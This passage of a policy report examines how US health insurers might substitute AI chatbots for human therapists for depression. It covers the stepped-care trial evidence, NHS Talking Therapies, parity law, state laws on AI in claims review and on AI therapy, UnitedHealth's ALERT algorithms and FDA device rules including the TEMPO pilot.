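Researchers have tested stepped care, with better results than those for fail-first rules. Annemieke van Straten and colleagues (2015) pooled ten trials of stepped care for depression, with 4,580 patients, and found an effect size of 0.34 compared with usual care after six months. This benefit is useful, but usual care often meant very little treatment. The trials also varied a great deal in what the steps were and when patients moved up. Van Straten and colleagues concluded that only limited evidence supported making stepped care the dominant way to organise treatment.

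Two other trials compared stepped care with seeing a therapist from the start, a comparison that matters more to a payer. Tine Nordgreen and colleagues (2016) randomised 173 Norwegian patients with panic disorder or social anxiety disorder. Some went straight to face-to-face CBT. The others started with information about their condition, moved on to guided internet CBT if they needed it, and saw a therapist in person only if that failed. In the stepped group, 40.0% recovered, compared with 43.2% of those who went straight to a therapist. About three-quarters of the stepped patients who recovered did so before the last step. But 41% of the stepped group dropped out, compared with 27% of the other group.

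David Mohr and colleagues (2019) ran a similar trial in the United States with about 310 depressed adults. One group got telephone CBT from the start, and the other got stepped care, which was guided internet CBT followed by telephone CBT for those who didn't improve. Stepped care was non-inferior and took 5.3 hours of therapist time per patient instead of 10.2, but patients were less satisfied with it.

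These are good results for stepped care, and a payer could reasonably cite them, but they depend on features that a fail-first rule tends to lack. A person guided the patients through the software, the researchers checked symptoms on a schedule, and patients who weren't improving moved up a step without having to ask an insurer. Even so, many patients in Norway dropped out.

Letting some patients skip the first step may also help. Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues (2022) tested this with 951 patients in English services. Some therapists used an algorithm to predict which patients would do badly with low-intensity treatment and sent them straight to more intensive treatment, while the others used ordinary stepped care. About 52% of patients in the algorithm group improved substantially, compared with 45% in ordinary stepped care, for roughly £100 more per patient. The algorithm, which was AI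 in a broad sense, sent more patients to therapists.

### NHS Talking Therapies

England has run stepped care nationally since 2008. NHS Talking Therapies, known until 2023 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, treats adults with depression and anxiety, who can refer themselves. At the lower step, practitioners with about a year of training guide patients through CBT workbooks or online programmes, mostly in short calls and messages. At the higher step, patients see a fully trained therapist. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire at every session, so staff can see within weeks whether they are improving.

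Severe cases are supposed to skip the lower step. NICE's 2022 depression guideline separates less severe from more severe cases at a PHQ-9 score of 16. It suggests starting less severe cases, which would include the office worker, with guided self-help, but tells clinicians to respect a patient's preference for something else. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety disorder should go straight to a therapist, whatever their depression score.

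The digital part is well supported by evidence when a person helps the patient use it. Derek Richards and colleagues (2020) randomised 361 patients in one English service to the online programme SilverCloud, with regular feedback from a practitioner, or to an eight-week wait. Depression scores fell by about 2.75 points more with the programme, nearly twice what the average app might achieve. In 2023 NICE conditionally recommended several digital therapies for the service, also with support from practitioners or therapists, while their makers collected more evidence.

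About half of the patients who finish a course of treatment recover, meaning they score above the cut-off on at least one of the two questionnaires at the start and below it on both at the end. That is impressive for a service of this size, though patients count as finishing if they attend as few as two sessions. In the year to March 2024, about 1.26 million people started treatment and about 670,000 finished a course, so perhaps a quarter of those who start are counted as recovered. Some of the others needed only advice or a referral elsewhere, and some presumably gave up.

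Critics argue that too many patients get stuck at the lower step, and there is reasonable evidence for a version of this. Services vary a good deal in how often they move patients up, and Alex Gyani and colleagues (2013) found that services that did so more often in the programme's first year had higher recovery rates. Patients can also face long waits after their first appointment. The BBC reported in 2019 that half of patients waited more than 28 days between their first and second sessions, and one in six more than 90 days, although the service was meeting its targets for the first appointment. A payer that counted a chatbot conversation as the start of treatment could meet a waiting-time target in the same way.

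Recovery at the lower step doesn't always last either. Shehzad Ali and colleagues (2017) followed 439 people who had recovered after low-intensity treatment, and 53% relapsed within a year. The psychologist Michael Scott (2018) claimed that only about 9% of the patients he interviewed had fully recovered, but all 90 were pursuing personal injury claims and are unlikely to be typical.

The AI that these services are known to use mostly handles tasks other than treatment. Limbic's intake chatbot, for example, asks patients about their symptoms and history before a clinician assesses them. Johanna Habicht and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for Limbic, found that referrals rose by 15% at services that used it and by 6% at similar services that didn't, with larger increases among ethnic minorities. This is a gain in access, but unless a service also hires more therapists, the extra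 patients may wait longer for the higher step. An American insurer can cite England as a precedent for starting patients on guided software, but not for starting them on a chatbot without human support.

### What a six-week first step could cost 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people with PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more ask for therapy and their plan gives them six weeks of a chatbot first. If 28% stop early, the average in app trials, then 280 stop and 720 finish. Suppose also that 40% of those who finish respond, roughly what the average app might achieve, and that a quarter of those who stop do so because they feel better. Then 358 people no longer need a therapist, at least for now, and 642 still do.

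How many of the 642 reach a therapist depends on the rules, as these invented percentages illustrate. Under step therapy, suppose 80% of those who finished the six weeks go on to therapy, but only 30% of those who stopped do, because the plan tells them to start again. Under stepped care, someone calls the patients who stop, and suppose 90% of those who finished and 70% of those who stopped go on to therapy.

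| | Step therapy | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Better after the chatbot | 358 | 358 |
| Reach a therapist late | 409 | 536 |
| Still ill and never reach one | 233 | 106 |

Some of the people in the last row would have dropped out of therapy too, so not all of them went untreated because of the chatbot. The difference of 127 people comes entirely from how the plan treats patients after the first step, since the software is the same. At $540 per course of therapy, the stricter rule saves the plan an extra $68,580, all of it on people who are still ill. For the 409 who do reach a therapist, a six-week delay adds up to about 47 years of waiting. It adds none if they would have waited that long anyway and kept their place in the queue.

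A shortage of therapists strengthens the case for stepped care. Suppose the plan's therapists have room for only 600 of the 1,000 patients. If everyone goes straight to therapy, 400 people get none, including some who are very ill, while some of the places go to people who would have recovered with a chatbot. Under stepped care, there is room for all 536 people who still need a therapist and come forward. Under step therapy, 191 places stay empty while 233 people are still ill. The plan could then cite the empty places as evidence that it has more therapists than its members need.

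## Insurance law as a limit on substitution

A US health plan that required depressed members to use a chatbot for six weeks before it paid for a therapist would probably break federal law. The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 bars plans from limiting mental health care more strictly than medical care. The law is much weaker against a plan that offers a free chatbot and keeps too few therapists in its network, which could lead members to use the chatbot instead.

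### Parity and a six-week chatbot rule

Some limits on care are numerical, such as 20 visits a year. Regulators call the others nonquantitative treatment limitations. The federal parity regulation, published in the eCFR as *Parity in mental health and substance use disorder benefits*, lists fail-first rules as an example. The chatbot rule would count as a fail-first rule because the regulation's wording covers therapies in general, not only drugs. The Department of Labor's *Warning Signs* also lists fail-first rules among the limits that need closer analysis.

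Parity law allows a plan to have a fail-first rule for mental health if the reasoning and evidence behind the rule are "comparable to, and are applied no more stringently than," those behind the plan's limits on medical care. The comparison has to stay within one class of benefits. Therapy from a network clinician is outpatient care and drugs are a separate class, so a plan couldn't defend the chatbot rule by pointing to its step therapy for arthritis drugs.

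A plan would need an outpatient example to defend its chatbot rule. A fairly good one is that many plans won't pay for an MRI scan for ordinary back pain until the patient has tried about six weeks of exercise, physical therapy or other simple treatment. The plan might argue that its chatbot rule does the same for depression.

| | MRI for back pain | Therapist for depression |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Six weeks of simple treatment | Six weeks of a chatbot |
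| Evidence for the first step | Guidelines advise against early scans, because most back pain improves and a scan rarely changes the treatment | No trial has shown that an unguided chatbot is about as good as individual therapy |
| Who can skip it | Patients with warning signs, such as leg weakness or a history of cancer | Whoever the plan exempts |
| What the patient is waiting for | A test | The treatment itself |

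The argument fails mainly for lack of evidence. The plan could exempt suicidal patients and those with high PHQ-9 scores, but it couldn't supply the missing trials. A rule that started patients on a guided CBT programme would be much easier to defend. Since 2021 plans have had to keep a written comparison of this kind for their limits and give it to regulators on request, so a plan would at least have to write down its case for the chatbot.

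In one example in the regulation, an employer offers a few counselling sessions through an employee assistance programme, and its health plan pays for mental health care only after a worker has used them up. The plan violates parity because it has no such requirement for medical care. By the same reasoning, an employer presumably can't make workers use a chatbot first, even one bought through the assistance programme.

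The regulation also lists exclusions for failing to complete a course of treatment. When the office worker gave up on her chatbot after ten days and her plan told her to start again, the plan would have been imposing this second kind of limit, and would have to justify it too.

Her lawyer might also argue that six weeks is a numerical limit, since the regulation lists "days in a waiting period" among the limits on treatment. Numerical limits face a stricter test. The plan would have to impose the same type of limit on at least two-thirds of its outpatient medical care, measured by what it expects to pay. A plan is unlikely to make most medical patients wait six weeks on purpose.

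A weakness of parity is that a plan can comply by treating medical patients just as badly. If a plan also required an exercise app before physical therapy and a diet app before a dietitian, on equally thin evidence, its chatbot rule might pass. Regulators applying the test have to decide only whether the plan is equally strict about medical care, not whether the chatbot works.

The law also does little to limit the price difference between a therapist and a chatbot. A plan can't charge a higher copayment for therapy than for most comparable medical visits, but it can offer the chatbot for free. The office worker would still pay $460 for ten sessions with a therapist.

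### The unenforced 2024 rule

The Biden administration tried to regulate less visible limits on care with a new parity rule in September 2024. Plans would have had to collect data on whether their limits made mental health care harder to get than medical care, and a material difference would have been a strong sign of a violation. The rule suggested tracking, among other measures, how often a plan approved a lower level of care than the patient had requested, which would come close to counting substitution directly.

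The rule also barred plans from relying on biased standards. In one of its examples, a plan waives step therapy for a physical illness if delay could cause severe or irreversible harm, but waives it for a mental illness only if the harm would be both severe and irreversible.

The ERISA Industry Committee, which represents large employers, sued to overturn parts of the rule in January 2025. That May, the three departments responsible for parity announced in the Department of Labor's *Statement of U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services* (2025) that they would not enforce the rule until 18 months after a final decision in the lawsuit. They also encouraged states to do the same.

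The pause covers only what the 2024 rule added. The 2008 law still applies, and so does the 2013 regulation, which already contained the comparability test and the examples on fail-first rules and counselling sessions. The pause therefore does little for a plan with a written chatbot-first rule. It helps a plan a good deal if members turn to a chatbot because they can't find a therapist, since the plan no longer has to measure that shift.

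In March 2026 the departments told the court that they would propose a replacement "no later than December 31, 2026," according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Plan Mental Health Parity Proposal by End of Year* (2026). The American Psychiatric Association objected in *APA Calls for Strong Mental Health Parity Protections* (2026) that the government should have defended the existing rule.

The older requirements are still being enforced, at least on paper. *Mental health parity enforcement is live* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the Labor Department told its investigators to concentrate on three areas: separate limits on mental health care, reviews of medical necessity, and the adequacy of networks. The first area seems to include a chatbot-first rule, although the department is mostly interested in blanket exclusions there. Investigators may also look at other limits, particularly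 if patients complain.

Employers and insurers have also complained about parity. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump administration takes on mental health parity*, reports that the Business Group on Health, an employers' organisation, still sees "significant gaps in the guidance" on how to show compliance. An association of companies that manage mental health benefits found the September guidance helpful. The uncertainty may help patients, since a cautious employer might avoid a chatbot-first rule that its lawyers couldn't clearly approve.

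A less cautious employer could reasonably expect not to get caught soon. The Department of Labor OIG (2025), the department's internal auditor, found that the department had become less able to enforce this part of parity, and cited falling staff numbers and the lack of legal deadlines for reviews. McDermott's *Mental health parity compliance challenges employer health plans* counts 42 letters from the department's reviews over two years. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus* reports that a bill introduced in June 2026 by Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, would give the department more money and explicit authority to hold insurers liable.

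Bettelheim notes that investigations can take a year or longer. Plans that break the law have had to change their limits, reprocess claims and pay for care they should have covered. Reprocessing helps patients who saw a therapist and got no reimbursement, but not people like the 233 in the earlier example who were still ill and never reached a therapist, because they would have no claims to reprocess.

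### Who defines medical necessity

Parity compares a plan's mental health limits with its other limits. In 2020, California's Senate Bill 855 added a standard that doesn't depend on that comparison. State-regulated plans must cover medically necessary treatment for all recognised mental disorders. The law defines medically necessary treatment as treatment that follows generally accepted standards of care and isn't primarily for the plan's economic benefit. When a plan reviews a patient's care, it must use criteria from non-profit professional associations and can't add stricter ones.

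Requiring six weeks with a chatbot looks very much like a stricter criterion. Plans may write their own criteria for new technology that the associations haven't covered yet, and an insurer could claim that a chatbot qualifies. But this argument seems weak, because the insurer would be refusing ordinary therapy, which the associations' criteria do cover.

Without a legal definition of medical necessity, a patient mostly depends on the one in the plan's contract, as *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* shows. In 2019 a federal judge found that the company, part of UnitedHealth, had refused care under internal guidelines that were stricter than accepted standards, and he later ordered it to reconsider tens of thousands of claims. An appeals court reversed that order, partly because the patients' plans did not require the company to cover all care that met accepted standards.

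### State step-therapy laws

More than 30 states let patients skip a step in some circumstances, for example if they have already tried the first treatment or it is likely to harm them. But most of these laws, like California's, define step therapy as a sequence of prescription drugs, so the office worker couldn't use them to get to a therapist, even if she had already tried a chatbot and it kept suggesting the same breathing exercise.

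Illinois may be an exception. Its Healthcare Protection Act, passed in 2024, bans step therapy in state-regulated plans from 2026, and its definition of step therapy appears to cover any requirement that patients use health care services in a set order. Other states could extend their laws to chatbots by changing a few words.

### Whether a chatbot can count as access

Network adequacy rules require a plan to have enough clinicians within reach, and some states also limit waiting times. In California, a plan must generally offer a non-urgent appointment with a therapist within ten business days. A conversation with a chatbot isn't an appointment with a licensed clinician, so on an ordinary reading of the rule it wouldn't satisfy this requirement.

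California also requires follow-up appointments within ten business days of the last one for patients in a course of treatment. The therapist in the earlier example, who saw each patient every four weeks with a chatbot in between, would exceed this limit. A longer gap is allowed only if a clinician records that it won't harm the patient, which is another reason it matters whether a clinician or a questionnaire handles intake.

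A supervised AI service is harder to classify. Suppose one licensed therapist oversees a chatbot with 2,000 users. The plan could list her in its directory as accepting new patients, and her caseload would never fill. If regulators counted a brief video call with her as the first appointment, the plan could meet its appointment deadline for every patient while the chatbot provided most of the care. Regulators could prevent this by counting hours of clinicians' time as well as names in a directory.

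Chatbots can also make a plan's network look better without counting as part of it. Members who settle for a chatbot, or give up on finding a therapist, stop asking for appointments, so the plan's average wait falls even if it hasn't added any therapists.

Parity law offers some help with thin networks, because regulators can examine how a plan sets its fees and admits clinicians. Bettelheim cites an analysis by the Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group, showing that four large insurance networks paid 16% to 59% less for mental health and addiction treatment than for physical care. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the Labor Department's September guidance treats it as a warning sign if a plan helps patients who can't find a medical provider in the network but offers no comparable help with mental health care. A plan would closely fit that description if it found an out-of-network cardiologist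 for one member but sent only a chatbot link to another who couldn't find a therapist.

### Appeals

A patient whose plan refuses to pay for therapy can appeal to the plan and then, in most private plans, to an independent reviewer. On request, the plan must give her its medical necessity criteria and the reason for the refusal. Under the federal process, the independent reviewer can consider whether the plan has complied with parity law as well as whether she needs the care.

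If a plan requires six weeks with a chatbot first, though, an appeal may take too long to matter. The plan usually has up to 30 days to decide an appeal about care the patient hasn't had yet, and the outside reviewer has up to 45 more. The patient could finish the six weeks before this process ends, since it can take almost 11 weeks. Urgent appeals are decided within about three days, but moderate depression often won't qualify as urgent.

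KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace denied in 2023. Patients can appeal only when a plan refuses something, so a member who can't find a therapist, or who accepts the chatbot because it is free, has nothing to appeal.

### Laws against denial by AI

Several states have recently restricted how insurers use AI to decide claims. Four of these laws give a reasonable idea of the range.

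| State | Year passed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2024 | Only a licensed clinician can deny care as medically unnecessary, and any AI tool must take account of the patient's own history |
| Texas | 2025 | An automated system can't make a denial, even in part |
| Nebraska | 2025 | AI can't be the only basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity |
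| Georgia | 2026 | AI can take part in decisions, but a licensed provider must review and approve any denial |

*State Legislative Activity* (American Medical Association, 2025) is the source for Texas and Nebraska, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) is the source for Georgia. Georgia's law takes effect in January 2027.

None of the four would clearly stop a chatbot-first rule. The plan can't let an algorithm refuse the office worker a therapist, but a doctor employed by the plan could see that she had used the chatbot for ten days instead of the required six weeks and refuse to pay for therapy. No AI would have taken part in that decision.

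The laws would matter more if the chatbot also judged her progress. Suppose it concluded in week six that she was doing well, and the plan therefore refused to cover therapy. Relying on that conclusion alone would break Nebraska's law, and giving it any weight might be illegal in Texas. In many states, a plan that wanted to use a chatbot both to treat patients and to decide whether they get therapy would need to keep the two uses separate.

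Arizona's 2025 law might apply to the doctor who only checks the log. It requires a plan's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity and use independent judgment, whether or not the plan uses AI. But a plan could try to avoid this requirement by making the six weeks a condition of coverage in the contract instead of a question of medical necessity.

Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter how many denials they issue, for which types of service, and whether they used AI. The insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise. These reports would reveal a sudden jump in psychotherapy denials, but they would not count members who accepted a chatbot without being denied therapy.

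According to *New Sheriff in Town?* (Darch, 2026), regulators had not yet enforced many of these new laws by June 2026. The penalties vary widely. In Georgia, a plan that skips the required physician oversight must automatically cover the service, which is probably worth more to a patient than a fine. Patients have also sued Cigna and UnitedHealth over automated decisions under older laws and contracts, and judges have let parts of both cases proceed. Darch also describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, so some of those laws may not last.

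The claims-review laws that Silverboard and colleagues and the American Medical Association describe govern how a plan refuses care, but not what it offers in place of that care. Some states restrict AI therapy, which could keep a plan from offering a chatbot as treatment, but those laws don't require the plan to offer a therapist instead.

The closest existing rules on substitution apply to public programmes. Under a 2023 federal rule, a Medicare Advantage plan generally can't deny care that meets Medicare's coverage criteria and direct the patient to different care instead. Medicaid plans can offer a cheaper substitute for a covered service, but they can't make a patient accept it. A similar provision in state insurance law would address insurers' requirements that patients try a chatbot first more directly than any of the AI laws do.

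### UnitedHealth's therapy algorithms

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used a programme called ALERT to find patients who seemed to be getting too much therapy and therapists who seemed to be giving too much. ALERT contained more than 50 algorithms at one point, according to questions ProPublica (2024) put to federal regulators. Staff with quotas then examined the cases, and the company cut off payment for some patients.

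Officials began to uncover this in about 2016. By the end of 2021, three states had found the programme illegal, according to ProPublica's investigation, republished by DCReport (2024). In August 2021 UnitedHealth agreed to pay more than $15 million to settle with New York and the Labor Department over ALERT and its cuts to therapists' fees. The company said then that it no longer used these practices and was committed to giving its members access to care.

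That settlement covered only plans in New York and those under federal jurisdiction, according to *UnitedHealth mental health policies put patient care at risk* (Becker's Behavioral Health). UnitedHealth also agreed to scale the programme back in California and Massachusetts. But ProPublica reported in November 2024 that the company had "quietly rebranded" it and was still flagging patients who had a lot of therapy in about 20 state Medicaid programmes. Care managers in those programmes call the patients' therapists for a consultation.

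A phone call is milder than a refusal to pay, and some patients stay too long in therapy that isn't helping them. Still, a therapist who keeps getting such calls may start ending treatment earlier, and no one would record that as a denial. An insurer that offers a chatbot could make the same call and suggest the chatbot as the next step.

The case is a fairly discouraging example of enforcement, because it took about five years and changed the company's conduct mainly where a regulator had jurisdiction. Regulators told ProPublica that the federal investigation didn't start with complaints from patients or clinicians. Patients could see that their coverage had ended, but not that an algorithm had selected them. Complaints may be just as unlikely to reveal that an insurer is replacing therapists with chatbots, because a member who gets an app instead of a therapist can't know how many others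 did too.

### Who escapes which law

| | Policy bought from an insurer | Plan the employer funds itself | Medicare | Medicaid managed care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal parity law | Yes, with few exceptions | Yes, except for small employers | No | Yes |
| State laws on medical necessity, step therapy and AI in claims review | Yes, where they exist | No | Mostly no | Depends on the state |
| Network or waiting-time rules | Often | Only through parity | Federal rules for Medicare Advantage | Federal and state rules |
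| Outside review of a refusal | Yes | Usually | A separate appeals system | A separate appeals system |

The largest gap is in plans that employers fund themselves, which the federal employee benefits law, ERISA, generally keeps states from regulating. Even a well-written state law against requiring patients to try a chatbot first could therefore miss most people with insurance through work.

Parity law has gaps too. It doesn't require employers to cover mental health care, so an employer that disliked the rules could drop the benefit, though few large employers would want to upset their staff by doing so. A plan can also get a one-year exemption if an actuary certifies that parity raised its total costs by more than 2% in the first year, or 1% in a later year.

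The office worker's employer funds its own plan, so she could rely on very little beyond parity and the federal right to appeal. If she lived in California, a neighbour insured by the company that runs her plan could also invoke the state's definition of medical necessity, its ten-day limit and its law on AI in claims review.

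## Device rules and therapy licensing laws

The office worker's employer is exempt from most state insurance law because it funds its own plan, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that makes her chatbot. The FDA decides what software can be sold as medical treatment, and states decide who may provide therapy, regardless of who pays. ERISA probably doesn't preempt a general licensing law, because such a law isn't aimed at benefit plans, so it could protect many workers whom state step-therapy laws don't cover. But legislators and regulators wrote these rules mostly with app makers and vulnerable users in mind, and the rules can have odd effects when an insurer or employer buys the chatbot.

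### Device or wellness product

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA infers that intention mostly from what the maker claims. An app that offers to "talk through a stressful day" is a wellness product, but the same app is a device if its maker advertises it as a treatment for major depression.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) divides mental health software into three groups: software that isn't a device, devices that pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce requirements that would otherwise apply (called "enforcement discretion"), and devices that need the agency's permission before anyone can sell them. MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots such as ChatGPT are currently outside the FDA's remit and that the agency has loosened some of its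 limits on what counts as wellness.

The FDA regulates companies that make and sell devices, not insurers' decisions about coverage. An employer can therefore buy a wellness chatbot and offer it to depressed staff, even if the maker has never claimed that it helps with depression.

### What clearance requires

Many devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. If no similar device is on sale and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA sets requirements for the new type of device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the strictest review.

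When the FDA authorised Pear's reSET in 2017, it created a category for computerised behavioural therapy. Makers must validate their software, analyse its hazards and run well-controlled clinical trials. The category covers prescription products that accompany a clinician's treatment, so a chatbot meant to replace the clinician couldn't easily claim to resemble them and would probably need the De Novo route. The newest product in the category is Motivista, a smartphone app for symptoms of schizophrenia such as low motivation. It is for use "as an adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care" (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista*).

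A label like that discourages substitution but doesn't prevent it. The FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so a doctor can prescribe the app to someone who is getting no other care, and a plan can pay for the app.

Makers of AI devices can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. This could help when a trial tested an older version of a chatbot, though it's unclear whether a plan could cover replacing the whole language model. Two speakers from MIT told the FDA's advisory committee that makers should have to give outside researchers a way to test the current version. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped to build Therabot, thought developers should do the testing while the FDA audits them. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research non-profit, doubted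 that an understaffed agency could evaluate products that change constantly.

### The committee's imaginary patient

That committee met on 6 November 2025 to advise on generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient who has repeatedly refused therapy and a label that limits the chatbot to people who are not in therapy.

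This example doesn't involve substitution, because the patient would have had no therapist anyway. But if an insurer used the same label, "not currently engaged in therapy" could also cover a member who wants a therapist and can't find one in the plan's network.

The committee saw benefits for people in rural areas and others with little access to care. But it wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse. It was more comfortable with the treatment being used for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. Members also doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison and wanted trials to measure how well patients function as well as their PHQ-9 scores.

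The FDA then asked the committee about selling the chatbot over the counter. The committee considered this much riskier, especially if the chatbot also made the diagnosis. Members suggested that trials might have to show that a chatbot working alone does as well as one with human involvement. Such trials would be useful to payers, but the committee can only advise the FDA.

Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, said insurers tended to favour cleared prescription products and did not yet cover standalone chatbots. Caroline Pearson of PHTI said its reviews had found self-guided tools effective for untreated people with mild to moderate symptoms. She said these tools generally saved money, while products that combined software with human care raised total spending. John Torous, a committee member, objected that many of the underlying studies used waiting lists or other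 inactive controls, and Pearson agreed this was a fair concern. If her cost estimates are right, payers save most on software without a guide, for which the evidence is weaker in people who score 10 or more.

### No authorised AI therapist yet

The FDA doesn't seem to have authorised any generative AI device for mental health by early December 2026. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by the maker of a mental health app, found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised a generative AI device for any condition. That broader statement may depend on how "generative AI device" is defined, because *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a cleared product, UpDoc, that uses an AI voice agent in a limited role.

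In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the discussion paper's approach would rate risk on two scales: how much the AI does by itself, and how bad the consequences would be if it were wrong. A chatbot that treated severe depression without a clinician would rate near the top of both. The discussion paper also suggests evaluating AI somewhat like doctors, with exams, supervised practice and regular re-evaluation.

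Another idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. If it does, some of the evidence that now comes from trials will come from insurers' members instead, and its value will depend largely on whether anyone tracks the members who stop using the product.

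None of this is policy, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as "for discussion purposes only". According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The device centre has also listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing.

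### TEMPO and the AI that phones Medicare patients

The FDA is already accepting more uncertainty for some Medicare patients. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected makers supply devices before authorisation to organisations in Medicare's ACCESS test. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets these main conditions:

1. The maker is based in the United States.
2. The device accompanies outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
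3. It poses no potential for serious risk to patients.
4. The exemption applies only within ACCESS.
5. The maker is expected to apply for authorisation eventually, using data from the pilot.

The FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It asks them for a plan to reduce risks and report harms, and for data supporting "a reasonable expectation" of benefit. Organisations must get patients' consent and tell them that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data (CMS). The FDA acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices work for these uses.

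Two of the first four companies chosen for the FDA's pilot make mental health products, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. SonderMind is supplying a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use the app.

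The other company, Limbic, has a product that comes much closer to replacing a therapist. In its Unpacked service, an AI voice agent phones patients for scheduled 20-minute CBT sessions. Clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. Patients need only a telephone, even a landline, which helps older people who don't use apps. Limbic also waives the patient's share of the cost.

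Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company had sent the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Innolitics points out that the public can't tell exactly which evidence the agency reviewed.

Nine months after the committee expressed concern about moderate to severe depression, the FDA was letting an AI treat people in that range, since ACCESS admits people for depression only if they score at least 10. The service differs from the committee's example mainly in that clinicians supervise it and ACCESS excludes suicidal patients. At the November meeting, a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few staff. The chief executive of one AI company answered that the rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. TEMPO's published conditions don't set a ratio of professionals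 to users.

Limbic is also pitching the service to accountable care organisations, which share in Medicare's savings. Its *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* invites them to refer depressed and anxious patients. CMS expects ACCESS payments not to affect how these groups' savings are calculated for 2026 and 2027. A therapist's ordinary fees count as spending, and ten hours with a psychologist cost Medicare $1,336. So a group that sends a patient to the AI instead of a therapist lowers its counted spending. Many older people with depression get no therapy, and for them the referral would add care. But the group has the same reason to refer a patient who would otherwise have seen a therapist.

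### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

State law can prohibit what the FDA allows. Three states passed laws on AI therapy in 2025, and *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) compares these laws with other states' approaches.

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI hold a therapy conversation? | No, even if a licensed professional is using it | No, if it is built to provide mental health care | Yes, with conditions |
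| What can therapists use AI for? | Paperwork and support, including treatment plans that they review and approve | Paperwork, which they must check | The chatbot law sets no similar limit |
| What escapes the law? | Self-help products that don't claim to be therapy | General products not built or sold for mental health care | Scripted exercises, and tools that only connect users with a therapist |
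| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500, or $5,000 in court |

Nevada's law also keeps AI out of the mental health work of school counsellors and psychologists.

In Utah, a mental health chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first use, after a week without use and whenever the user asks. A company can defend itself against a claim that it practised therapy without a licence if it has filed a detailed safety policy with the state. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* adds that a licensed therapist must have helped develop the product and the policy must put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

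Utah's privacy rule bars a chatbot's supplier from giving a user's messages or identifiable health information to a health plan unless the user asks it to. A plan that wanted proof of ten hours' chatbot use before it covered a therapist would probably need the member to request the transfer. The plan might try to make that request a condition of coverage, which the law doesn't clearly address.

The effect of a $10,000 fine depends on what counts as one violation. In the earlier example, a plan saves $490 for each patient who uses a $50 chatbot instead of $540 worth of therapy. If offering the chatbot is a single violation, the savings from about 20 patients would cover the fine. If each member's use is a separate violation, the plan would lose money by offering the chatbot, because each $490 saving would bring a $10,000 fine.

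### The laws of 2026

In the first three months of 2026, legislators in 36 states introduced more than 70 bills on chatbots. Most would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. Lopopolo names three states that have passed laws. Tennessee's law bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and Idaho's and Oregon's laws protect minors starting in 2027. None of the three seems likely to stop an insurer from offering adults a chatbot that discloses that it is software.

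New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to AI companions. They must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis service and remind them every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. Manatt quotes a narrow definition, which covers only chatbots that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. An insurer's chatbot might meet this definition, but one that only answers questions about CBT exercises would not.

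Utah may soon let AI renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, plans to pilot this there, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). Each AI renewal could save a payer the cost of a visit, but without the visit, a psychiatrist might not notice that a patient is no longer stable.

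### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

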